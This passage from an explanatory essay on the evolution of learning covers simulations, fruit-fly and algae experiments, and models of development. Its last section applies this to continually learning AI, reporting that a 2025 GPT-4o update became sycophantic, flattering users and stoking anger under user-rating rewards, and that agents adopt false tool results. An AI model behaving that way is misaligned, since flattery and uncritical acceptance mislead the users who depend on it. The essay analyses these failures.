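Giannakakis and colleagues ran the closest test of the two-state model in 2023. Their agents predict the value of food while the world switches at random between two environments, which set the values of the food's ingredients. In one environment, these values are evenly spaced between −1 and 1, and negative values stand for poison. The other environment multiplies each value by 1 − 2D, where D is the distance between the environments. The two are identical at D = 0, and at D = 1 every food becomes a poison and every poison a food.

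An agent estimates the value of each ingredient with a weight. After each prediction, it receives the food's true value plus random noise and adjusts its weights. Each weight starts at the ingredient's average value across the two environments, so an agent that never learns follows the middle policy for life.

Selection shapes the learning rule as well as the learning rate. Each adjustment is the learning rate times a sum of eight terms, each with its own coefficient, built from the amount of the ingredient, the prediction and the reward. A genetic algorithm sets the learning rate and the coefficients. In each generation, it keeps the 10% of agents with the lowest prediction error and replaces the rest with slightly altered copies of them.

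Across 100 combinations of distance and noise, the coefficients evolved to nearly the same rule:

change in weight = learning rate × amount of ingredient × (reward − prediction)

This is error correction of the kind the baker used, applied to several estimates at once.

The evolved learning rate rose with the distance between the environments and fell as rewards became noisier. When the environments were similar and the rewards noisy, it was about zero, and the agents kept their starting weights for life. The 1/s − 3 condition implies the same pattern, since halving the distance between the states quarters the noise variance that a learner can tolerate.

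As the switching rate increased from zero, the evolved learning rate rose quickly to a peak, then declined slowly to zero. More frequent switches at first require faster learning, but eventually each environment is too brief for learning to help, and the agents do best by staying near the average of the environments.

In a variation, the agent decided whether to eat each food, and its fitness was the total value of what it ate. A different rule evolved, which compared the reward with a threshold that depended on the agent's decision. But the learning rate still responded to distance, noise and switching in broadly the same way.

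### Agents that must find their food

Giannakakis and colleagues then put the learning network into agents that moved around a two-dimensional space for 5,000 steps. A second network controlled each agent's movement. This network evolved over generations but did not learn within an agent's lifetime.

In moving agents, the learning rate again rose with the distance between environments, although the environment in this test never switched during an agent's life. The rate also fell as switching became more frequent, but without the initial rise seen in stationary agents, perhaps because moving agents ate too rarely or lived too briefly to show it. The researchers report no test of noise in moving agents, so the evidence that noise can drive the learning rate to zero comes only from the stationary ones.

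The tidy learning rule did not carry over either. The evolved coefficients showed almost no pattern, and some agents learned values with the wrong sign. These agents did as well as the others because their movement networks had evolved to approach food that their learning networks rated as bad.

A follow-up paper, *Network bottlenecks and task structure control the evolution of interpretable learning rules* (Giannakakis, Khajehabdollahi and Levina, 2024), found the same variety of learning rules in 20 separately evolved populations. When the learning network could output only "good" or "bad", the rules became more alike and average fitness rose from 137 to 287. A learning rule is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the rest of the agent uses its output. In principle, a movement network could do the shrinking that the learning rule doesn't.

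### A life too short for learning

An agent may have no reason to learn even in a world that never changes during its life. *Learning Not to Learn* (Lange and Sprekeler, 2020) studies an agent that chooses between two arms of a slot machine a fixed number of times, T, and knows T. One arm always pays 0. The other arm's average payout stays constant within a life but varies between lives, with a mean of −1, and each pull of it adds random noise.

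The agent can always choose the safe arm, or it can spend its first n pulls exploring the uncertain arm and then keep whichever looks better. Exploring gives an expected total reward of

−n + (T − n) × G(n)

where G(n) is the expected reward from each later pull. It grows with n, because a longer trial makes the agent less likely to choose the wrong arm. Suppose the uncertain arm's average payout has a standard deviation of 1 between lives, which makes it the better arm in 16% of them. The formula then gives these thresholds:

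| Standard deviation of the noise in each pull | Shortest life in which exploring is worthwhile | Best number of exploratory pulls in that life |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 1 |
| 1 | 41 | 1 |
| 3 | 368 | 9 |

The boundary between learning and not learning is sharp. With a noise level of 3, an agent that will live for 367 pulls should never try the uncertain arm, while one that will live for 368 pulls should try it nine times. Trying it once or twice would be worse than either, because those pulls lose reward on average and give too little information to make up for the loss.

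Lange and Sprekeler trained neural networks with memory on many such lives, and the networks reproduced this division. The researchers then trained 1,000 networks, differing only in their random starting points, on a problem close to the boundary, on the side where learning was slightly better. The networks split into one group that never tried the uncertain arm and another that explored and learned. Further from the boundary, all 1,000 behaved similarly. A single training run near the boundary is therefore poor evidence of which strategy is best.

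These agents don't learn because exploring gives up reward and too little time remains to earn it back. This is consistent with Good's theorem, since the information isn't free. Lag can't explain the result, because the arms don't change during a life. Misjudged cues can't either, because the formula assumes an agent that knows exactly how noisy the arms are. The agent that doesn't learn also isn't averaging, because it commits to one arm.

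The same thing happened in a maze with a small reward in a fixed place and larger rewards in places that changed from one life to the next. Agents trained for short lives went straight to the small reward, and agents trained for longer lives searched for the larger ones. Both groups did worse when their lives were longer or shorter than the ones they had trained for.

Lange and Sprekeler suspect that in a changing world, how long conditions last would matter in the same way as an agent's lifetime. The analogy is reasonable, because a change in conditions makes old knowledge useless, as death does. But a change can also do further harm, because an agent that survives it may keep acting on what it learned before.

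### Accurate agents that fall behind

In an older simulation, *Choosing Fitness-Enhancing Innovations Can Be Detrimental under Fluctuating Environments*, Xue, Costopoulos and Guichard (2011) found that agents can do worse by judging the present too well. They considered environments that change slowly in one direction and then suddenly reverse. An agent that follows the slow change closely is poorly adapted to the new conditions when the reversal comes.

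Suppose the best action is 0, 1, 2 and 3 on successive steps, then drops back to 0 and repeats. At each step the agent moves towards the current best action, but only as far as its speed allows. Once its behaviour has settled into a cycle, its misses are as follows:

| Agent | Miss at 0 | Miss at 1 | Miss at 2 | Miss at 3 | Mean squared miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves up to 1 per step | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
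| Moves up to 0.5 per step | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.88 |
| Stays at 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.25 |

The faster agent is exactly right three times in four, but its average loss is higher than the slower agent's. Its disadvantage grows if large misses are especially harmful, for example if a miss of 2 is fatal and a miss of 1.5 is not. An agent that could move 3 per step would do better than all of these agents, so the result depends on reversals being too fast for them to follow.

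In the evolutionary version, offspring copied their parent's behaviour and inherited, with small mutations, its ability to tell whether a new behaviour would suit the present environment. If fitness fell steeply enough as the mismatch between behaviour and environment grew, populations evolved an intermediate ability, even though a better one had no direct drawback. Xue and colleagues also used 400,000 years of temperature data from the Vostok ice core in Antarctica, where long periods of cooling end in rapid warming. The simulated populations' ability rose during the slow changes and fell after each reversal.

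These agents never receive a misleading cue. They lose because their behaviour lags behind the environment, they can't forecast a reversal, and they can't return to behaviour that worked before. Xue and colleagues acknowledge all three limits and don't claim that human foresight evolved this way. An agent with even a rough memory of the cycle could avoid much of the loss, so the result applies best to animals that can judge the present but not predict the future.

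### Change between generations

More recent models simulate worlds that change only between lives. *A neural network model for the evolution of learning in changing environments* (Kozielska and Weissing, 2024) gives each animal a small neural network that predicts the quality of food from a cue such as colour. The animal can spend the start of its life learning, by sampling foods and correcting its predictions, and the rest eating. A life lasts 500 steps, so each step spent learning leaves one fewer for eating.

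In the simulations, the cue that signalled the best food shifted every 1, 10 or 100 generations. Learning disappeared when the shifts were small and came every 100 generations, because selection could keep the inherited predictions accurate and animals that didn't learn had more time to eat. When shifts came every generation, animals evolved to learn for about 17 steps. Learning was less likely to evolve at all in animals that lived for only 50 steps.

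Learning also evolved less readily when only a narrow range of cues indicated good food, even though mistakes were more harmful in that case. Most of the foods an animal sampled were almost worthless, so it learned little from them about which cues indicated good food.

Wherever learning survived, its rate was about 0.5, regardless of how often or how far the best food shifted. This differs from the rise and fall that Giannakakis and colleagues found, but learners face different tasks in the two models. In Kozielska and Weissing's model, feedback is exact and nothing changes during an animal's life. Once animals rely on learning, each generation therefore has much the same task, however recently the best food last shifted. The frequency of change affects whether animals learn but has little effect on how fast they learn.

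In *The forces at hand*, Le (2026) derives an approximate condition for selection to favour plasticity in a similar world. Each organism has 20 traits, and its genes either fix a trait at 0 or 1 or leave it open. An organism does well only if all 20 match a target. It guesses its open traits repeatedly until they are all correct. Its fitness ranges from 1 for failure to 20 for immediate success, and is higher the sooner it succeeds. In each generation, one value in the target flips with probability ψ. An organism whose genes fix the flipped trait can no longer succeed, but one that leaves it open can still learn the new value.

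For an organism whose fixed traits were all correct before any flip, leaving one more trait open has two effects:

- benefit = (ψ/20) × (fitness with the extra open trait − 1)
- cost = (1 − ψ × fraction of traits now fixed) × (fitness lost through slower learning)

Selection favours opening the trait to learning only if the benefit outweighs the drawbacks. In a world that never changes, ψ is 0, so learning has no benefit.

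Suppose an organism has five open traits and guesses each by tossing a coin. It needs 32 attempts on average, and a sixth open trait would double that to 64. Opening it is worthwhile only if the target changes in more than 45% of generations. If the organism instead copies successful members of the previous generation, and so guesses each trait correctly 90% of the time, the threshold falls to about 0.4%. Learning from others reduces the number of attempts that plasticity requires, but plasticity is still beneficial only if the environment changes.

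The simulations broadly agreed with the predictions. In an unchanging world, selection opposed plasticity in all 132 runs. In a changing world, selection began to favour plasticity at rates of change close to the predicted thresholds, though usually slightly above them. Populations that couldn't copy never reached their threshold. Even at ψ = 0.005, only a quarter of these populations still had members that could match the target at the end.

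This confirms Kozielska and Weissing's finding that stable worlds remove learning. It also gives a reason to doubt many older simulations, which treated the plasticity left at the end of a run as evidence that selection had favoured it. In one set of Le's runs in an unchanging world, 27.5% of traits were still open after 3,000 generations. Copying had made open traits almost harmless, so some traits became open throughout the population by chance.

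Similarly, when animals stopped learning in Kozielska and Weissing's model, their learning rates no longer mattered and drifted, in some cases to above 3. The near-zero rates in Giannakakis and colleagues' simulation are harder to attribute to chance, because rates not under selection would have scattered.

Le's condition has no upper limit on the rate of change, so faster change always makes plasticity more valuable. This is because the target stays the same throughout each life and every success is unmistakable. Traits also can't take values between 0 and 1, so the model has no intermediate policy that could outperform plasticity.

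### Turning learning on and off

In most of these models, an agent either learns at one rate or doesn't learn at all. In *Evolution of behavioral flexibility and the forming and breaking of habits* (Leimar, Dall and colleagues, 2026), an agent can stop learning and start again. A forager chooses among eight foods and learns their value, but pays less attention to predators while learning. Once its choices become consistent enough, it stops learning and repeats its last choice out of habit. It starts learning again when a cue, such as a change of season, shows that the environment is new.

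In the main example, the environment changed once, halfway through a life of up to 1,000 meals. A forager that never stopped learning would have a 62% chance of surviving to the end, compared with 85% for one that relied entirely on habit. The evolved foragers survived 84% of the time and still nearly always ate the best food once they had formed a habit. One of them formed its habit after only 14 meals in the new environment.

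Noise lowered the evolved learning rate, as in the older simulations, from 0.95 when rewards were predictable to 0.66 when they were noisy. It also made habits take about three times as long to form. These foragers therefore respond to noise by learning more slowly and for longer, which an agent limited to a constant learning rate cannot do.

Habits still evolved when learning did not increase the risk from predators, but they took longer to form. Leimar and colleagues suggest that a forager already eating well risks finding something worse if it keeps sampling. Selection acted against habits when the environment changed often and habits gave little or no protection from predators. Fast change thus helped keep these foragers learning, whereas it stopped Giannakakis and colleagues' agents from learning.

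Much of the difference between the two models comes from what agents do when they don't learn. A forager that stops learning commits to one food, which may be a bad choice after the next change, while an agent that stays at the average of two environments is never very wrong in either. The foragers in the main model also get a reliable cue for when to discard old estimates. Without one, they can evolve to treat a run of low rewards as a sign of change, but this works less well when rewards are noisy.

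### How much depends on the learning rule?

The rule that evolved in Giannakakis and colleagues' simulation has no shrinkage, so an agent can become more cautious only by learning more slowly. The table shows how much this matters in the two-state model when the noise (σ) equals the distance (d) from the middle policy to either state. Losses are in units of d², so the middle policy's loss is 1.

| Switching rate s | Best α without shrinkage | Loss | Best α with shrinkage | Best multiplier | Loss |
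|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.97 | 0.06 |
| 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.32 | 0.87 |

As the world changes faster, the best learning rate for an agent that can't shrink its estimates rises and then falls to zero, as it did in the simulation. If the agent can shrink them, the best rate keeps rising, so it should forget old readings sooner but respond less to what it has learned. At s = 0.25, selection would stop an agent without shrinkage from learning at all, while one with shrinkage would learn quickly and lose 13% less than the middle policy.

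The eight-term rule could have produced shrinkage in one case, D = 1, where the two environments average to zero. A rule that subtracted more than the full prediction would then have scaled its estimates down towards zero. The evolved coefficients stayed close to plain error correction, but those runs used a switching rate of 0.01, where the table's best multiplier is 0.89, so any shrinkage may have been too slight to notice. When D was between 0 and 1, no term in the rule could pull the weights back to the average.

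When agents evolve a learning rate of zero because of noise or fast switching, this may therefore reflect the limits of their learning rule rather than a world in which learning is useless. The findings about short lives and stable worlds don't have this weakness, because shrinking an estimate doesn't recover the time spent acquiring it, and learning can't improve on inherited behaviour that is already right.

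Ku and colleagues tested a more flexible learner. They trained small Transformers to predict points on a curve from ten noisy examples in the prompt, and varied how quickly the curve changed during training. A network could use the prompt, what it had stored in its weights, or both, and it could learn how much to rely on noisy examples. When the curve changed quickly and the examples were accurate, networks relied on the prompt. As the curve became more stable, they relied more on their weights, and when it never changed, the prompt had almost no effect on their predictions.

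This agrees with the evolutionary models about when an agent should respond to present cues, but it doesn't show whether the networks averaged when neither source was useful. Ku and colleagues measured whether each prediction was closer to the prompt's curve or to the current training curve. If the training curve changes completely at every step, a network that always predicts the average curve will score halfway between the two, and so will a network that relies equally on both sources.

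In a second task, the networks had to label handwritten characters, and the prompt included a labelled example of the same character. When these labels were always correct, the networks kept using the prompt even if nothing ever changed. Biological theory predicts that plasticity will disappear in such an environment, because maintaining it takes resources. Ku and colleagues suggest that using a prompt may take a Transformer almost no extra resources, or that memorising labels for 1,623 characters is much harder than copying one.

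To test the second explanation, they reduced the number of characters to 100 in a nearly stable world where 95% of the prompt's labels were correct. The networks now relied on memory early in training and only later switched to the prompt. So the strategy a network uses at a given point in training depends partly on which one it can learn first, not only on which works best in the long run. Kozielska and Weissing had a related problem with their simulated animals. Learning did not help networks that started with random connections, so selection might have removed it before it became useful. They therefore made every animal learn for 20 steps during the first 10,000 generations, then let the length of the learning period evolve.

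## When does learning evolve in living populations?

Biologists often describe learning as an adaptation to change, because an animal in an unchanging world could inherit the right behaviour. In 1991 the biologist David Stephens pointed out that change can also select against learning, because it makes experience go out of date.

Stephens resolved the paradox by asking when the change happens in relation to an animal's life. *On the Evolution of Learning* (Bergman and Feldman, 1994) summarises his conclusion that learning is useful when conditions change between generations but are regular within one. Inherited behaviour is then unreliable, but experience is a good guide because conditions stay regular during an animal's life. Kozielska and Weissing's simulated animals evolved to learn when the best food changed only between lifetimes.

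*Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment* (Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo, 2019) points out that models still differ in what they mean by change, and that few experiments test them directly. Aimee Dunlap and Stephens had already proposed a clearer way to divide change into separate components, and their paper *Reliability, uncertainty, and costs in the evolution of animal learning* (2016) explains how this resolves the paradox.

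Whether learning is better depends on the fixity of the best action, p, and the reliability of experience, r. Fixity is the probability that the usual best action is best this time. If there are two actions and mistakes are equally harmful, learning is better when r is greater than p. This is Godfrey-Smith's condition for choices with no middle option, with past experience as the cue.

Suppose a fly can lay its eggs on oranges or pineapples, and its experience correctly tells it which is better 80% of the time. If oranges are better in 90% of generations, the fly should always choose oranges. If they are better in only 60%, it should learn. But if they are better in 60% and conditions change within the fly's life, so that its experience is right only 55% of the time, it should always choose oranges.

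### Fruit flies that evolved to learn, or not to

Mery and Kawecki (2002), in *Experimental evolution of learning ability in fruit flies*, developed a way to test such ideas. They gave flies two foods to lay eggs on, one of which contained quinine, a bitter substance that flies avoid. Hours later, the flies chose between the same foods without quinine. Flies that had learned still avoided the food that had been bitter. After 51 generations under conditions that favoured this kind of learning, the populations had become better at it.

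In her doctoral thesis, *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory*, Dunlap-Lehtilä (2009) used the same method but varied how useful learning was. She kept flies for 30 generations in environments that differed in how reliable experience was and how fixed the best action was. Whether learning evolved depended on the combination of the two. Hollis and Guillette report in *Associative Learning in Insects* that flies evolved to learn only where experience was more reliable than a fixed choice.

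Reliability also affects what animals learn about. Rats readily learn to avoid a sweet drink that makes them ill, but not one that comes with an electric shock to the feet. Biologists had long attributed such differences to the species' history, which nobody could observe. Dunlap told her university's news service that these earlier explanations were only hindsight (UMSL, 2014).

In *Experimental evolution of prepared learning*, Dunlap and Stephens (2014) kept flies for 40 generations in environments that differed in how reliably odour and colour each indicated which food to avoid. Flies learned better from the cue that had been reliable for their ancestors than from the other one. The researchers set up the environments but didn't choose good learners to breed from, as *Evolutionary explanation for why some lessons more easily learned than others* (2014) explains, so this is a fairly direct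 test of the theory.

*Experimental Evolutionary Biology of Learning in Drosophila melanogaster* (Mery, 2003) reports that learning ability can also evolve in a constant environment, even though p is 1 there and a fixed choice should do best. One likely reason is that a population's inherited preferences take time to adapt to its environment. Until they do, a fly that learns can make the right choice even if its inherited preference is wrong. The condition r > p compares learning with the best fixed behaviour, which the population may not yet have.

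### Do any animals not learn?

Hollis and Guillette raise a broader objection. If learning evolves only under certain conditions, some insects should have little or no ability to learn, yet researchers have found learning in nearly every kind of insect they have tested. Hollis and Guillette's own work found it even in antlion larvae, which sit and wait for prey and so seemed unlikely to need it. They suggest that any nervous system can learn, and that models like Dunlap and Stephens's describe when selection overrides this ability.

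The evidence for universal learning has gaps. Hollis and Guillette's own survey lists no studies of mayflies, termites, earwigs and several other groups. Even if learning is universal, the condition r > p can still predict how much an animal relies on it for a particular choice.

Fawcett and Frankenhuis describe research on how long male soapberry bugs guard their mates, which matters more when females are scarce. In Oklahoma, the sex ratio varies unpredictably between generations, and males adjust their guarding to the ratio they have experienced. In Florida, where the ratio is more stable, males guard for a fixed time and don't adjust even when researchers expose them to varying ratios in the laboratory.

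Comparisons between species are harder to interpret. *Species differences in learning about gustatory and visual stimuli* (Burns and Saltz, 2024) tested two closely related fruit flies. *Drosophila simulans* lives on many kinds of fruit, while *Drosophila sechellia* lives almost entirely on one. If a varied diet favours learning, the generalist should learn more. The study found no evidence that the generalist learned in any of the tests, while the specialist learned to avoid tastes paired with quinine. Surprisingly, the specialist also learned to approach visual patterns paired with quinine.

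This doesn't refute the theory, because nobody has measured r and p for these species in the wild. A varied diet lowers p, but it may make experience with one fruit a poor guide to the next. Other researchers have found that both species can learn to avoid odours paired with a shock, so the generalist's failure seems specific to the task.

### Algae in unpredictable salt water

Plasticity more generally doesn't require a brain, so experiments can test it in single-celled algae. Leung, Rescan and colleagues (2020), in *Reduced phenotypic plasticity evolves in less predictable environments*, studied *Dunaliella salina*, a salt-lake alga that changes its shape and contents as the salinity changes. They kept 32 populations for about 500 generations and changed the salinity at random twice a week. The average salinity and the expected amount of variation were the same for every population. The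 populations differed only in how strongly one salinity predicted the next, with intended correlations of −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 0.9.

Leung and colleagues then put samples from each population into low- and high-salinity water and measured the cells' size, internal complexity and chlorophyll. They measured a population's plasticity by how much these traits differed between its low- and high-salinity samples. After ten days, populations from less predictable environments were clearly less plastic. Predictability, measured as the squared correlation between successive salinities, explained 62% of the variation in plasticity between populations.

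Populations with correlations of −0.5 and 0.5 evolved similar plasticity, although the salinity changed by larger amounts when the correlation was negative. This suggests that predictability mattered more than the size of the changes. (The measure records how much cells changed but not in which direction, so it could not by itself reveal a response that had reversed, like those in Scheiner's simulations.)

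Another four populations lived at a constant salinity, where plasticity was no use. They stayed about as plastic as populations from highly predictable environments. If maintaining plasticity greatly reduced fitness, they should have lost it. Selection against misleading responses therefore seems to have been stronger than any selection against the ability to respond. This is the clearest evidence from a living population that organisms can evolve to respond less because their environment is unpredictable, rather than because maintaining plasticity reduces their fitness.

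The effect appeared only when the populations were growing slowly. During rapid growth, cells looked similar at any salinity. In the first few hours, they swelled or shrank regardless of their history because water moved in or out. Leung, Grulois and colleagues (2023), in *Phenotypic plasticity evolves at multiple biological levels in response to environmental predictability*, found reduced plasticity in gene activity and chemical marks on the DNA as well as in cell shape.

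Similar experiments with fruit flies and temperature have given less consistent results. Manenti, Loeschcke and colleagues (2015), in *Phenotypic plasticity is not affected by experimental evolution*, compared constant, predictable and unpredictable temperatures and found no effect on plasticity. Vinton, Ibbott and colleagues (2025), in *Environmental predictability drives different routes to adaptation*, kept nine populations for 11 generations either at a constant 27°C, on a regular daily cycle between 21°C and 33°C, or with the steps of that cycle in random order. They then raised flies from each population at 27°C for two generations to remove the direct effects of the earlier temperatures. Flies from the regular cycle survived better, while flies from the random treatment laid fewer eggs.

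The fly experiment lasted only eleven generations, compared with 500 for the algae, and its random treatment was more predictable than the name suggests. Vinton and colleagues drew a new order of temperatures each Monday and repeated it every day for a week, so on most days a fly could in principle have used that day's temperatures to predict the next day's. The experiment shows that the pattern of change affects survival and fertility, but it is a weaker test of whether unpredictability selects against plasticity.

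### What learning costs

Although biologists have rarely found that plasticity in general reduces fitness, they have measured several disadvantages of learning. The most obvious, as Mery explains, is that a learner starts out ignorant. Bumblebees need practice before they can handle a new kind of flower efficiently, and some young birds die because they aren't yet good at finding food.

This cost can outweigh an advantage later in life. Suppose a fixed choice between two foods is right 80% of the time. A learner guesses at first and is right half the time, then is right 90% of the time once it has enough experience. The learner does better overall only if it guesses for less than a quarter of its choices.

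Storing what it has learned further reduces an animal's survival and reproduction. Fruit flies that form long-term memories live shorter lives and lay fewer eggs. The ability to learn can do harm even if an animal never uses it. Flies from populations that evolved to learn better live shorter lives whether or not they learn anything, and among cabbage white butterflies, better learners have fewer eggs. Conversely, when researchers selected flies for slower ageing or for surviving on poor food as larvae, the flies became worse at learning.

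How much such losses of fitness matter depends on how far r exceeds p. If experience is right 70% of the time, a fixed choice is right 60% of the time, and fitness is proportional to the number of correct choices, learning is worthwhile only if it reduces fitness by less than about 14%. If experience is right 95% of the time, the limit rises to about 37%.

Learning can also have substantial benefits. Hollis and Guillette describe an experiment that let grasshoppers choose between good and poor food. For one group, the food's location, colour and taste always indicated which was better, while for the other group these signs varied at random. The first group ended up with 15% more fat and 11% more of other tissue, and finished its last stage of growth in 7% less time. The costs of learning are therefore most likely to determine whether it evolves when learning is only slightly better than a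 fixed choice.

### When fixed development is best

Growth, unlike learning, often can't be reversed. In *Sensitive periods, but not critical periods, evolve in a fluctuating environment*, Walasek, Frankenhuis and Panchanathan (2022) modelled organisms that build their bodies gradually in a world that switches between two states as a Markov process. Development lasts ten steps. At each step, the organism receives a cue to the current state, then either waits or adds a small, permanent specialisation for one of the states. Adulthood then lasts 1, 5 or 20 steps. At each adult step, every specialisation for the current state raises fitness, and every specialisation for the other state lowers it by the same amount.

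Fixed development was the best policy only when unequal switching rates made one state more common and either cues were unreliable or adulthood was long. When the two states were equally common, the best policy always used cues, even if they were only 55% reliable or persistence was as low as 0.2.

Suppose, for example, that the environment switches from its common state to its rare one with probability 0.1 per step, and switches back with probability 0.2. It is then in the common state two-thirds of the time. An organism should prepare for the rare state only if it expects to spend more than half of its adult life in that state.

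| Length of adulthood | Expected share of adulthood in the rare state if adulthood starts in it | How sure the organism must be that adulthood will start in the rare state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 100% | More than 50% |
| 5 steps | 70% | More than 63% |
| 20 steps | 44% | No certainty is enough |

With an adulthood of 20 steps, even an organism that knows it will start in the rare state should prepare for the common one. When adulthood is short, the obstacle to learning is poor cues. If cues are 55% reliable, each one that points to the rare state raises its odds by a factor of 11/9, but the chance of a switch before the next cue lowers them again. Even an endless run of such cues would only raise the probability of the rare state towards 50%, never above it, so the organism gains nothing by using them.

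The length of adulthood matters this much only because adults in this model can't change. Walasek and colleagues note that in another model, where adults can keep adjusting, a long life favours plasticity.

When plasticity is worthwhile, the model also predicts the sensitive period, the time in development when an organism should respond most to its environment. If the state switches often, this period is usually best placed near the end of development, because late cues are the best guide to adult conditions. Male bulb mites fit this pattern, since their food supply in the last stages of growth determines whether they become fighters or a less aggressive type called scramblers. In a stable environment, Fawcett and Frankenhuis expect plasticity to decline with age, as the organism becomes more certain of its surroundings.

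Cue reliability can also change as an animal grows. For example, a young male's size compared with his rivals becomes a better guide to his adult strength as he matures. *An evolutionary model of sensitive periods when the reliability of cues varies* (Walasek, Frankenhuis and Panchanathan, 2021) models a world whose state stays the same throughout development while cue reliability varies between 55% and 95%. Late sensitive periods evolved only if reliability increased with age.

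The 2022 model gives plasticity almost every advantage, so the narrow range in which fixed development wins is weak evidence against the idea that not adapting is often best. Organisms lose no fitness by sampling cues or staying plastic, and they have evolved to suit the exact cue reliability and switching rates. They also follow the best possible policy, so by Good's theorem a fixed policy can at best do equally well.

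The payoffs also do little to reward a compromise. An organism that builds five specialisations for each state gains and loses equal amounts in either, so its payoff is halfway between those of a perfect match and a complete mismatch. Under squared loss, the same compromise would earn three-quarters of the full payoff and would be much harder to beat. When Walasek and colleagues doubled the penalty for wrong specialisations, organisms sometimes waited instead of specialising, but the general pattern stayed the same.

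The model is therefore good evidence that an organism able to use its cues properly should seldom ignore them, but much weaker evidence about organisms that sacrifice some fitness to learn or that respond to cues using rules suited to a different environment.

### When a reliable cue stops being reliable

That mismatch can arise when an environment changes faster than a population evolves. Suppose a population has evolved the best response, under squared loss, to a cue that is 95% reliable. If the reliability falls and the response stays the same, the population responds too strongly to the cue, as the baker did. Its response beats the middle policy, which ignores the cue, only while reliability is above 72.5%. At 60%, its loss is 45% higher than the middle policy's.

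Climate change is making some of the seasonal cues that animals use less reliable. Snowshoe hares turn white in autumn in response to shortening days. Where snow now arrives later and melts earlier, hares are more often white on bare ground, where predators can easily see them, and those hares survive less well. Great tits in the Netherlands time their egg-laying partly by early spring temperatures, so that their chicks hatch when caterpillars are plentiful. The caterpillar season has shifted earlier by more than the birds' laying dates have, so many chicks hatch too late.

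In these cases day length is still a perfect guide to the date, so the cue is no noisier than before, but a given date no longer predicts the same snow cover. Responding less strongly to day length would not solve the problem, because the hare needs to change colour at a different time.

Even an outdated cue may be better than none. Suppose a hare stays white for five months a year, snow now lies for only four of them, and being white without snow is as dangerous as being brown in snow. The hare is the wrong colour for one month a year, while a hare that stayed brown all year would be the wrong colour for four. Staying brown becomes better only when snow lies for less than two and a half months.

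Evolution can correct such responses, but perhaps not soon enough. Leung and colleagues suggest that losing plasticity could help species survive where climate change makes conditions less predictable, because their responses would be wrong less often. The algae in their study reproduced about once a day and went through 500 generations in less than a year and a half, while an animal that breeds once a year would need 500 years.

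An animal that can learn how reliable its cues are could adjust within its own lifetime. Walasek and colleagues cite experiments in which people, other primates and rodents do this. But Dunlap and Stephens's flies learned best from whichever kind of cue had been useful to their ancestors. So when an old cue fails, animals may be slow to learn from a better cue of another kind.

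## What does unreliable feedback cost AI systems that keep learning?

An AI system that keeps learning after release can go wrong in the same way as an animal whose cues stop being reliable. Much of its feedback also comes from people's opinions or its own earlier output, either of which can be wrong in the same direction every time.

### Noise and bias

Suppose a chatbot can answer frankly or flatteringly, and its developer trains it towards whichever style most raters prefer. Frank answers are better for its users. If the raters are merely careless, each might have a 60% chance of preferring the frank style, independently of the others, and a majority of 101 raters would then prefer it 98% of the time. If the raters like flattery, that chance might be only 40% for each rater, and a majority of 101 would prefer the frank style only 2% of the time.

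Noise from careless ratings averages out as feedback accumulates, but ratings from people who like flattery are biased, so collecting more of them increases the system's confidence in the wrong answer.

Slow learning reduces the error from noise but not the error from bias. For a learner with a constant learning rate α, noise with standard deviation σ adds ασ²/(2 − α) to the squared error. If σ is 10, lowering α from 0.2 to 0.02 cuts this from 11 to 1. But if every reading is also 5 units too high, the estimate eventually becomes 5 units too high at any learning rate, which adds 25 to the squared error. Slow learning only delays this. At α = 0.01, the estimate has picked up about 10% of the bias after 10 readings, 63% after 100 and 95% after 300.

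Language-model agents, which carry out tasks by calling tools such as search engines, show a similar difference. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) compares agents that see a tool's output with otherwise identical agents that don't. Accurate output helped agents a great deal, but persistently misleading output left them worse off than no output. Agents could recover if accurate output arrived later, so isolated errors were less harmful than repeated ones.

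Agents also rely too much on their tools. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) gave 14 models false results through three kinds of tool. On average, the models adopted more than a third of the false results from each kind, and 68% of those from web search. They often did so even when they gave the right answer without the tool, and some did so despite questioning the result in their written reasoning. Prompting the models to verify results reduced this overreliance, with little loss of accuracy when the tools were right.

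### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, stoked their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. The problem was clear by 27 April, and OpenAI began restoring the previous version the next day.

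OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, which makes answers that earn a higher reward more likely. The reward combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct and whether it is safe. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says these ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and the company believes the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

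An informative signal can do harm when it gets too much weight. Suppose that one extra unit of flattery lowers the main signal by 2 points and raises users' ratings by 3. If ratings make up 30% of the reward, the total changes by 0.3 × 3 − 0.7 × 2 = −0.5, so training discourages flattery. If they make up 50%, the total changes by +0.5, so training encourages it. The ratings reveal mistakes equally well in both cases. The baker who overrated a tip moved too many loaves once, but training can keep pushing behaviour in the rewarded direction, so a modest change in the ratings' weight may change behaviour a great deal.

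OpenAI's checks did not stop the release. The standard evaluations looked good, but none of those that guided the decision measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company went ahead because the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. The user trial was unlikely to expose the bias because it relied on the same kind of approval that had skewed the training.

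The episode doesn't show how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, and OpenAI thinks each change may have contributed. Its account doesn't describe a test that removed only the ratings. The case also doesn't show that developers should ignore users' ratings. Because OpenAI trained this model before releasing it, the case can't show how a system behaves if it learns continuously.

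OpenAI said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction may be a less biased signal, but it takes longer to arrive, so a system that depends on it will be slower to detect a real change.

### Classifiers that learn from their own guesses

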